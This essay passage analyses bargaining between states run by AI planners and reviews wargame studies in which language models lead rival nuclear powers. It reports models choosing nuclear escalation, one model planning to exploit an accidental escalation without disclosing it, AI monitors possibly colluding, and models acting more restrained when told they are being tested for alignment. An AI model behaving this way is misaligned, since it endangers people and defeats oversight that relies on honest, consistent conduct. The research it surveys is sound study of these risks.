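A side can disclose only what it knows about itself. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret, so the parties to a conflict may well disagree about who would win. He is writing about a war between humanity and AI systems with goals of their own, so only part of his argument applies to two states with AI planners.

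The measurement problem applies here too. If A has never used its AI-directed drones in a war, opening its files would give B some test results but not the true odds. The two planners might also draw different conclusions from the same results, and if both were too optimistic, there might be no division that both preferred to war.

Goldstein also expects AI capabilities to grow in sudden jumps, which would make the commitment problem worse. A settlement that reflects today's balance of power may not survive the release of a better model. A conditional commitment could in theory bind the stronger side in advance, but it would have to bind every later version of the planner too. Goldstein instead proposes capping increases in AI capabilities.

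He is also concerned that AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, which would leave the two sides without obvious limits to observe in a war. Two states with AI planners would still have all three. Planners built by similar methods might also interpret evidence more similarly than a person and a machine would, which should reduce disagreement.

### Secrecy and the program in use

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code that makes decisions separate from the code that holds secrets, so that an inspection is less likely to reveal war plans. They also suggest putting copies of both planners in a sealed computer, where the copies can read each other in full but report back only what each side's conditions allow. The computer would erase its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else.

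The sealed computer doesn't need a mediator to make decisions, but both states would have to trust the machine. If A built it, B would suspect a hidden channel back to A. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects more broadly that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that the two sides may implement commitments in incompatible ways. Planners built from separately trained neural networks may be unable to recognize each other's promises, as DiGiovanni and Clifton also warn.

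B must also be sure that the program it inspected is the one A will use. Suppose A can replace a restrained program with one that looks the same to B but attacks. B's program will hold back in either case, so A gains by making the switch. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both sides can always do this, and neither picks its program at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the game without inspection. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both sides attack.

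Imperfect inspection can still deter A from switching. Suppose B detects a switch in time with probability d. If A switches, it gets 1 if B catches it and 5 if not, an average of 5 − 4d. A gets 3 for holding back, so it should keep its word if d is at least 1/2. If a successful surprise attack were worth 100 instead of 5, B would have to catch about 98 percent of switches. Inspection is therefore least reliable as a safeguard when a surprise attack would be decisive.

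Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight simple programs that had only partial information about each other. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the rival's identity that this information removed. In one setting, a program held back only if it was at least 80 percent sure of facing a rival it would choose to spare. At 47 percent transparency, every equilibrium was mutual attack, but at 48 percent full restraint became possible and every simulated population reached it. Programs that insisted on certainty needed complete transparency to reach restraint.

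The exact figures depend on the programs in the simulation, but they suggest that better inspection might achieve nothing until it passes a threshold. Duclaux and colleagues regard the cooperation as a danger because they worry that AI systems meant to check each other might collude instead.

### Making a clash less costly

Planners that can't agree on who should get the bridge might still agree to make a fight over it less destructive. In the game of Chicken described earlier, each side holds firm with probability 1/12 and gets about 1.92 on average. Suppose the two governments arrange for each side to lose 1 instead of 10 in a clash, perhaps by keeping heavy weapons away from the bridge. If both planners still hold firm with probability 1/12, each side's average rises to about 1.98.

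But if the planners recalculate, each holds firm with probability 1/3, and the average falls to about 1.67. The arrangement helps only if something stops the planners from taking advantage of it.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how the sides play that leaves none of them worse off, whatever they would have done otherwise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* why this is useful when the sides disagree about what would happen without a deal. Tossing a coin for the bridge would give each side 2 on average, but if each expects the other to yield, each expects to get 3 without the toss and rejects it. Making a clash less damaging doesn't hurt a side that expects to win, provided that the change doesn't make its rival bolder.

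*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of replacing a war with a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. If the territory is worth 1 to each side and the odds are even, the lottery has an expected value of 0.5 for each side. A war that reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 has an expected value of 0.4.

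A might still object to the lottery. When the alternative is war, B will accept 0.4, so A can demand 0.6. But B will refuse 0.4 if the alternative is a lottery worth 0.5 to each side, which leaves A 0.1 worse off. A therefore has reason to agree to the lottery only if B's planner is committed to accepting the same offers it would accept if the alternative were war. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group where DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé worked on their paper, summarizes the principle in its research agenda as reducing the costs of conflict while bargaining "as if the costs were the same".

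The rule has to bind A as well. Suppose A thinks there is a 45 percent chance that war would cost B 0.3, so that B would accept 0.2, and a 55 percent chance that it would cost B only 0.1. If refusal leads to war, demanding 0.8 brings A 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.4, or 0.58, so A prefers to demand 0.6, which B accepts in either case. If refusal leads to the lottery, demanding 0.8 brings A 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.5, or about 0.64, so A demands 0.8. If B's costs are high, B then gets 0.2 instead of 0.4, so an arrangement meant to leave nobody worse off has harmed B.

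Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this problem by changing all the payoffs without changing the incentives. In the bridge dispute, this could mean halving every payoff and adding 1.5. Winning would still bring 3, sharing would bring 2.5 instead of 2, yielding 2 instead of 1, and a clash −3.5 instead of −10. Each planner would still hold firm with probability 1/12, even after recalculating, and its average payoff would rise from 1.92 to 2.46.

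When one side wins the bridge, the two payoffs now add up to 5 instead of 4, and the difficulty is finding the extra value. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version of Chicken, it comes from one player conceding completely, an option that player would never normally choose. This produces a larger total gain, and the winner compensates the player who conceded. If the bridge dispute offers no such option, A and B can't make the clash less harmful without changing the incentives. An outside party could make up the shortfall through a contract similar to insurance, but few outside parties would want to insure against a war.

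A related idea is to give the planner a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that draws threats away from what its side really values. Suppose B threatens to destroy A's power station. A could build its planner to care about an empty building as much as the power station, and to give in equally often to threats against either. If a threat against the building is easier to carry out, B should threaten that instead. B gains as much as before when the threat works, and if it fails and B carries it out, A loses only an empty building.

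*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) stresses that surrogate goals must be credible to work. Credibility would be hard for A to achieve in a crisis. If B suspects that A's government would overrule a planner that was about to give up territory to protect an empty building, B will go back to threatening the power station.

### Whether both sides would accept the same arrangement

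Many outcomes may improve on a clash, and each side will prefer the ones that favor it. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this with programs that can renegotiate. Each program first works out what would happen if both sides followed their original plans. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise they follow their original plans.

They prove that, under certain assumptions, each side does at least as well by its own estimate if it is willing to renegotiate. The main assumption is that rivals won't treat a side worse for being willing. Each side should also be willing to accept an improvement that gives it the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. In the bridge dispute this is 1, the payoff for yielding to a firm rival. Suppose both sides are about to clash, and the programs instead withdraw both armies and close the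 bridge for a year, which is worth 1 to each. A side that accepts this gets the same as it would by yielding, so its willingness gives the rival no new way to exploit it.

However, it may make both sides more likely to hold firm. Holding firm now brings 3 if the rival yields and 1 if it doesn't, while yielding brings 2 or 1 in the same cases. Two planners that recalculated would always hold firm and get 1 each, which is much better than −10 but worse than the 1.92 they averaged before. DiGiovanni and colleagues guarantee each side only a payoff of 1, and they show that the sides may fail to improve on it.

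The Center on Long-Term Risk treats this as an open problem. It expects a side to take part only if doing so won't encourage its rival to demand more. It considers two definitions of this condition, the first requiring that the rival's demands don't depend on whether the side takes part, and the second that they don't depend on whether the rival expects it to. A surrogate goal might meet the second definition if A's planner adopted the goal before deciding what to demand, because the planner would then care about the threats its demands might provoke.

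Planners that can read each other's code may also end up in a commitment race. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe a program that insists on its preferred outcome unless it meets a rival that can never back down. If A expects B to submit this program, A's best response is a program that always holds firm. If B expects the same of A, both submit programs that always hold firm. These programs clash even though each can read the other perfectly, because neither contains an instruction to act on what it reads.

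Slow verification creates a similar danger. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60 percent of a disputed resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the two clashed, but a rival that knew about the promise could exploit it by demanding more. Both systems might therefore prefer to keep their demands unconditional.

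The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the systems or their developers might first make commitments that rule these improvements out. It plans to test whether current models make this mistake. So far, its researchers have found informally that the models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background.

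## Experiments with language models as rival leaders

Because researchers can't watch two AI planners in a real crisis, they put language models in charge of invented states and record every move. These experiments are wargames, which *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) defines as simulations of conflicts in which the participants' decisions influence later events.

A language model is a poor match for the optimizing planner that the theory describes. It learned from human writing, so when it plays a country's leader it may imitate what leaders and strategists have written instead of working out which move has the best expected result. But armed forces can already ask such models for advice, and these games show how two models treat each other over many turns.

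### Early games between invented nations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat, make military and diplomatic decisions for invented nations. The models picked from a list of actions ranging from trade agreements and messages to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, and a language model worked out the consequences. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five showed statistically significant escalation at the start. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but most of the models occasionally made a violent or nuclear move.

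*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, recounts that some language models developed arms-race dynamics, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Richardson's equations produce smooth growth, so they can't explain these jumps.

In a policy brief on the experiment, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI mentions a 2021 finding that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use. The finding predates ChatGPT, so the format of a game may encourage nuclear use regardless of who is playing.

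### How Payne's crisis game works

Kenneth Payne of King's College London describes a more detailed set of games in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead two nuclear powers loosely modeled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had better technology and 1,944 warheads to State Beta's 347, but Beta had 140 army divisions to Alpha's 16.

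Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total, and the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, three times as many as in the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next action, wrote a public signal of what it meant to do, and privately chose an action that didn't have to match the signal. Both sides moved simultaneously. According to Payne's appendix, a model saw its rival's signal only on the following turn, along with the action the rival had taken. A signal therefore couldn't warn the rival about the move it announced, but it could affect the sender's reputation and carry threats about later turns.

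The models chose from 30 options, which Payne adapted from the strategist Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder". Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their starting positions. Another 11 ranged from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war, and the last ten were nuclear. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1000 but showed the models only the verbal descriptions. All-out conventional war had a value of 100, a single tactical nuclear strike 450, a threat to destroy the rival's cities 850, and all-out nuclear war 1000.

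### What the models chose

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use (450 or above) in 95 percent of the games and the level of a strategic threat (850 or above) in 76 percent. The table gives each model's record, with percentages calculated over its 14 appearances. A self-play game counts as two appearances.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
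| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached 450 or above | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached 850 or above | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

The 95 percent figure slightly overstates how often a model decided to use a nuclear weapon. The options at 850 and 950 are threats, so a side could pass 450 without firing anything, and Payne reports three such threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon. His counts of all-out war include moves that a random accident made more extreme than the model had chosen, and his counts of tactical use probably do too.

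Nuclear use was also much rarer per decision than per game. Payne's appendix lists only 28 choices of 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of about 650, or roughly 11 percent. An average game contained about 30 choices, and a 10 percent chance at each of 30 independent choices gives a 96 percent chance of at least one nuclear choice. A model that would choose restraint nine times out of ten could therefore produce the observed rate per game. That rate is still the more important figure, because the first nuclear strike would matter most in a real crisis.

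Only GPT-5.2's game against itself stayed below 450. It ran for the full 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. One side slowly lost a little territory. Payne treats GPT-5.2's caution as a strategic failure, because the model lost all its other games without a deadline. But he also says his code didn't specify what the leaders should maximize. A government that cared more about avoiding nuclear war than about losing a little territory might consider this the best result of the 21 games.

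No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was returning forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7 percent of choices. When a model de-escalated, it became less violent but gave nothing up. Payne suggests that training may have made capitulation harder to learn than escalation, or that the models may have predicted that any concession would ruin their reputation.

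### GPT-5.2 under a deadline

Nine games had no deadline other than the 40-turn limit. In the other 12, Payne announced that the game would end after 12 to 20 turns and that the side holding more territory would win. GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games against other models and six of its eight games with a deadline. It reached 450 in every game it played with a deadline, but in only one of its six appearances in open-ended games.

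In a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won outright.

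Models can abandon restraint when they know which round is last, as they did in Chupilkin's simpler games. The models in Payne's open-ended games also knew that play would stop after 40 turns. Two games lasted that long, and knowing the last turn changed Claude's behavior but not GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 stayed restrained to the end against itself, while Claude, playing GPT-5.2, signaled a deployment of tactical nuclear weapons and threatened its rival's cities.

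GPT-5.2 may have been responding to the consequences of losing at the deadline. In the mineral contest, Payne told both sides that there was no partial victory and that the loser would get nothing. In other scenarios, defeat meant the destruction of the regime or the country. Payne acknowledges that he can't separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, because he ran no scenario both with and without one.

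The reversal is probably more than luck. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games against other models, the chance of it losing all four open-ended games would have been only about 3 percent. But Claude was the opponent in three of those four games and in only three of the eight with a deadline. The clearest comparison is therefore between the games against Claude, where GPT-5.2 lost all three without a deadline and won all three with one.

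Payne also describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for restraint in a game against Gemini. After 18 mostly restrained turns, GPT-5.2 ordered multiple tactical nuclear strikes, and an accident turned them into all-out nuclear war. But its signal on that turn matched the action it chose, so the signal wasn't deceptive. The strikes were unexpected because Gemini had predicted only a conventional attack.

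All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the tournament. Two were accidents involving GPT-5.2, which had chosen options rated 725 and 950. Gemini chose the third deliberately, on turn 4 of a game against GPT-5.2. Payne had told both sides that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. An optimizing planner that believed this would have had good reason to strike on turn 1.

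Claude was more skeptical in the same scenario. Playing against Gemini, it noted that confidence in its intelligence was only moderate and opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. Gemini reduced its escalation in response. Claude then gradually escalated and won.

### Threats and mutual credibility

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. The rival de-escalated on the next turn after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which include signals and threats as well as strikes. For actions at 450 or above, the figure is 18 percent in his main text and 14 percent (4 of 28) in his appendix. The discrepancy may come from a single case.

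Payne doesn't report how often models de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, so we can't judge whether the threats had any effect. If models did so 10 percent of the time without threats, a rate of 25 percent after threats would be a considerable success.

Payne's test of conditional threats also misses some successes. He counted 285 statements of the form "if you do this, we will do that" and found that the rival de-escalated after 27 percent of them. Suppose Alpha threatens to retaliate if Beta uses a nuclear weapon, and Beta continues its conventional attack at the same intensity. The threat may have prevented a nuclear strike, but Payne would count it as a failure because Beta didn't de-escalate.

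The models often misjudged each other. GPT-5.2's reasoning attributed Claude's repeated escalation beyond its signals to poor self-control, while Claude's own reasoning suggests it was deliberate. Claude's action matched its signal 84 percent of the time when the action had a value below 200, but exceeded the signal 70 percent of the time when the value was between 200 and 500. On average, GPT-5.2 predicted milder actions than its rivals took, Gemini predicted harsher ones, and Claude's predictions had almost no bias either way.

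Payne argues that when two sides believe each other's threats, the conflict can speed up because both sides become more confident. Theorists often assume that this mutual credibility will deter both sides. Payne's evidence is the three self-play games.

| Pair | Credibility of both sides | First nuclear-level action | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
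| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

These games don't support the claim. Copies of GPT-5.2 found each other as credible as copies of Claude did, yet the GPT-5.2 pair played for 40 turns without an escalation spiral. Gemini's copies trusted each other least and took nuclear-level action earliest. The figures for the first nuclear-level action apparently include signaling as well as nuclear use, since Payne describes Claude's move on turn 4 as use, but GPT-5.2's pair never went beyond signaling.

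Each pair also played only one game. Claude's copies played a rising power and a declining one, while GPT-5.2's played a test of alliance leadership, so the scenarios could explain even the difference between those two games. The content of each side's commitments probably mattered more than their credibility. Rivals could believe that Claude would escalate and that GPT-5.2 would hold back.

### Accidents that no model explained

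The study reports accidental escalation in 18 of its 21 games, or 86 percent. The simulation imposed these accidents, so the figure does not mean that the models lost control of their own decisions in most games. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the program would replace it with one that was one to three steps higher. The 86 percent therefore mostly reflects the accident rate that Payne set and how often the models chose nuclear-level actions.

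After an accidental escalation, only the affected side knew that it was unintended. Payne prompted that side to consider telling its rival, but no model ever did so explicitly. Some planned to exploit the confusion. Gemini, for example, reasoned that an accident had made it look more willing to take risks than it was, and decided to use this to secure its gains.

The rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this a fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain what others do by their character instead of their circumstances. It might also have been a sensible inference when a model had often exceeded its signals before. If a rival deliberately exceeds its signals on 30 percent of nuclear turns and accidents make it do so on another 10 percent, three-quarters of these cases are deliberate.

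These accidents resemble Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" more closely than most laboratory games do, because a model that chose a nuclear option also took a risk it couldn't control. But that risk was small, and the models had too little information about its size to bargain over it precisely.

### How the rules and prompts encourage escalation

Payne's scoring rewarded whichever side escalated further. After each turn, the side with the higher-valued action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two values, and a lead of 5 points won the game. Conventional and diplomatic actions were worth between 3 and 100, so they could differ by at most 97. The difference between all-out conventional war and the use of a single tactical nuclear weapon was 350. The models received the changes in territory after each turn but not these values.

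The game's rules may explain the absence of concessions better than the models' training does. A concession had a negative value, so it widened the gap in the rival's favor. It also couldn't bring peace. A game ended only when one side won enough territory, one side surrendered, both chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, or time ran out. The models could propose a ceasefire, but no rule let them end the game by agreeing to one or by dividing the territory, so the game had no bargaining range in Fearon's sense.

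Another rule may have encouraged models to use nuclear weapons before threatening cities. A threat to destroy cities normally counted as 850, but until either side had reached 450, it counted as only 350 when the program calculated territorial gains. Payne meant the rule to distinguish threatening nuclear use from carrying it out, but it also meant that a threat to destroy cities could gain more territory after a tactical strike.

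Retaliation was weaker than in mutual deterrence between real states. A nuclear attack that won enough territory ended the game before the victim had another turn to strike back with its surviving forces. Nuclear combat destroyed forces on both sides, but civilian deaths did not lower the score. A planner that took these rules as its objective would have good reason to seek a decisive attack.

The prompts also pushed models toward standing firm. In the alliance scenario, Payne told them that backing down would lead several partners to defect. In the regime survival scenario, he wrote that there were good reasons for the nuclear taboo (the belief that using nuclear weapons is unacceptable), but added that "all options must be considered". He described Alpha's president as cautious but worried about looking weak, and Beta's premier as unpredictable, dramatic and very tolerant of risk. Gemini's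 boasts about its "intuitive with bravado" style came almost word for word from the premier's profile.

The program's memory also sustained suspicion. Each model saw its rival's signals and actions from the previous five turns, but if the rival had taken a nuclear-level action that went far beyond its signal, a record of this could stay visible for ten turns or more. The program kept no such record of restraint, so the bias toward suspicion came partly from the program itself, unlike in Jervis's spiral model.

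Payne answers the charge that he led the models into Cold War behavior by pointing out that models given identical scenarios and profiles behaved very differently, and that each model's style persisted whichever state it led. The design didn't determine everything, since GPT-5.2's copies avoided nuclear use entirely. But a rule can push all three models toward escalation and still leave them different. Measuring that push would require running the same models under a different rule.

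### Escalation that began with an objective

League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got very different results when they changed the rules of their game. In their first setup, the border dispute that stopped short of war, the players chose their own goals and described their moves in their own words. League and Dawson then gave Red, one of the two states, new tactical nuclear weapons to shift the balance in its favor. The players again avoided war, this time without nuclear demonstrations.

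In the third setup, Red had the explicit objective of resolving the border dispute on its own terms. This time the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suggest that escalation in such games may come from the objective rather than the models' dispositions.

Such an objective leaves little room for compromise, like that of a planner that gets credit only for holding the whole disputed strip. The players in the first two setups could revise their goals when a crisis became dangerous. The third setup is therefore closer to the subject of this theory, a planner pursuing an objective that someone else has set. A government could, however, set a less demanding objective.

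League and Dawson ran each setup only a few times and did not name the model they used. They also warn that their first two setups differed from Payne's games in having neither specified goals nor a menu of moves. Nuclear use began in their third setup, which added an objective but kept the free-form moves. This suggests that the objective mattered in their own game, but it doesn't show whether removing the menu would have reduced escalation in Payne's games.

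One proposal is to run a few hundred games with one fixed version of a model and one scenario, varying the objective and the menu of options separately. Repeating a single setup wouldn't be enough, because every copy of a model may have the same bias. A thousand games would then measure that bias precisely without showing where it came from.

### What the models may have learned from strategists

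In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) attribute the escalation to the models' training text. Strategists such as Schelling and Kahn wrote extensively about threats, commitment and resolve, but much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a limited nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on enemies believing them. Their private doubts seldom appear in the training data.

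This explanation is plausible, but it can't account for all the results. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in Payne's open-ended games and in his games with deadlines, even though its training text was the same. Both explanations could be right, with training text supplying the coercive strategies and the objective and deadline determining when a model uses them.

Payne also considers reinforcement learning from human feedback, the later stage of training in which human raters reward helpful and harmless answers. He links this training to GPT-5.2's restraint, which he thinks held until defeat seemed certain, but he adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. Panda and Reddie incorrectly describe him as linking the training to escalation.

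An experiment comparing languages offers indirect evidence about training text. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a state on the last of ten rounds, after a fixed history of escalation. Only that state had nuclear weapons, so it didn't have to fear retaliation. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. This would make sense if Japanese writing treats nuclear weapons with more horror, but changing the language could also affect a model's reasoning in other ways.

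The models may sometimes repeat history instead of responding to the game. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever was happening in the game. A model that repeats history may seem to be a shrewd strategist in simulations of past crises but not in a crisis with no precedent.

### Wargames as evidence about AI planners

Panda and Reddie think treating games between AI models as wargames is a category error. They see wargames as a way to study how people think under pressure, and games between models show only how the models behave. League and Dawson reply that the players' decisions are worth studying whether or not the players are human. Panda and Reddie's objection is strong if a researcher wants to predict how two presidents would act, but much weaker if the question is how two AI advisers would act, because the models are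 then the subject of the study.

A more serious problem is that small changes in a question can alter a model's answer. Jensen and colleagues, from the research institute CSIS and the company Scale AI, gave eight models about 9,500 nuclear-policy prompts, five times each. On prompts about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. In most of Payne's tournament, each pair of models played a given scenario only once, so the results are a small sample of what those models might do.

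In the same benchmark, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, depending on the model. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea. A model's advice can thus change with the state it advises, which makes it more likely that the leader profiles influenced Payne's results. However, the benchmark tested single decisions, so it can't show how advice changes as a rival responds.

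Models may also be more aggressive when a decision is presented as a game than they would be when advising a real government. When Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer. When he presented the decision as a move in an academic game, all nine took part.

Language models can become less willing to start a war when they are told that they are being tested for safety. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. When he added a sentence saying that they were being tested for alignment with human values, all 20 became less willing, and their average rating fell from about 21 to 7. The probability of winning was the most important factor for 17 models without the added sentence but for only eight with it, while civilian casualties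 became the most important factor for the other 12. A model's restraint in a safety test is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

Payne's study has no human players for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the nuclear use came from the models and how much would have come from anyone trying to win under the same rules. Jensen and colleagues describe an earlier US-China wargame, without nuclear options, in which Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. But the models' responses shifted when the scenario changed.

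Payne used a May 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4 and expected newer models to replace all three in his games soon. Chupilkin's September survey included more recent models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But each model in the survey gave separate ratings, and no rival responded to its choices, so neither study shows how these newer models would behave against each other over a whole crisis.
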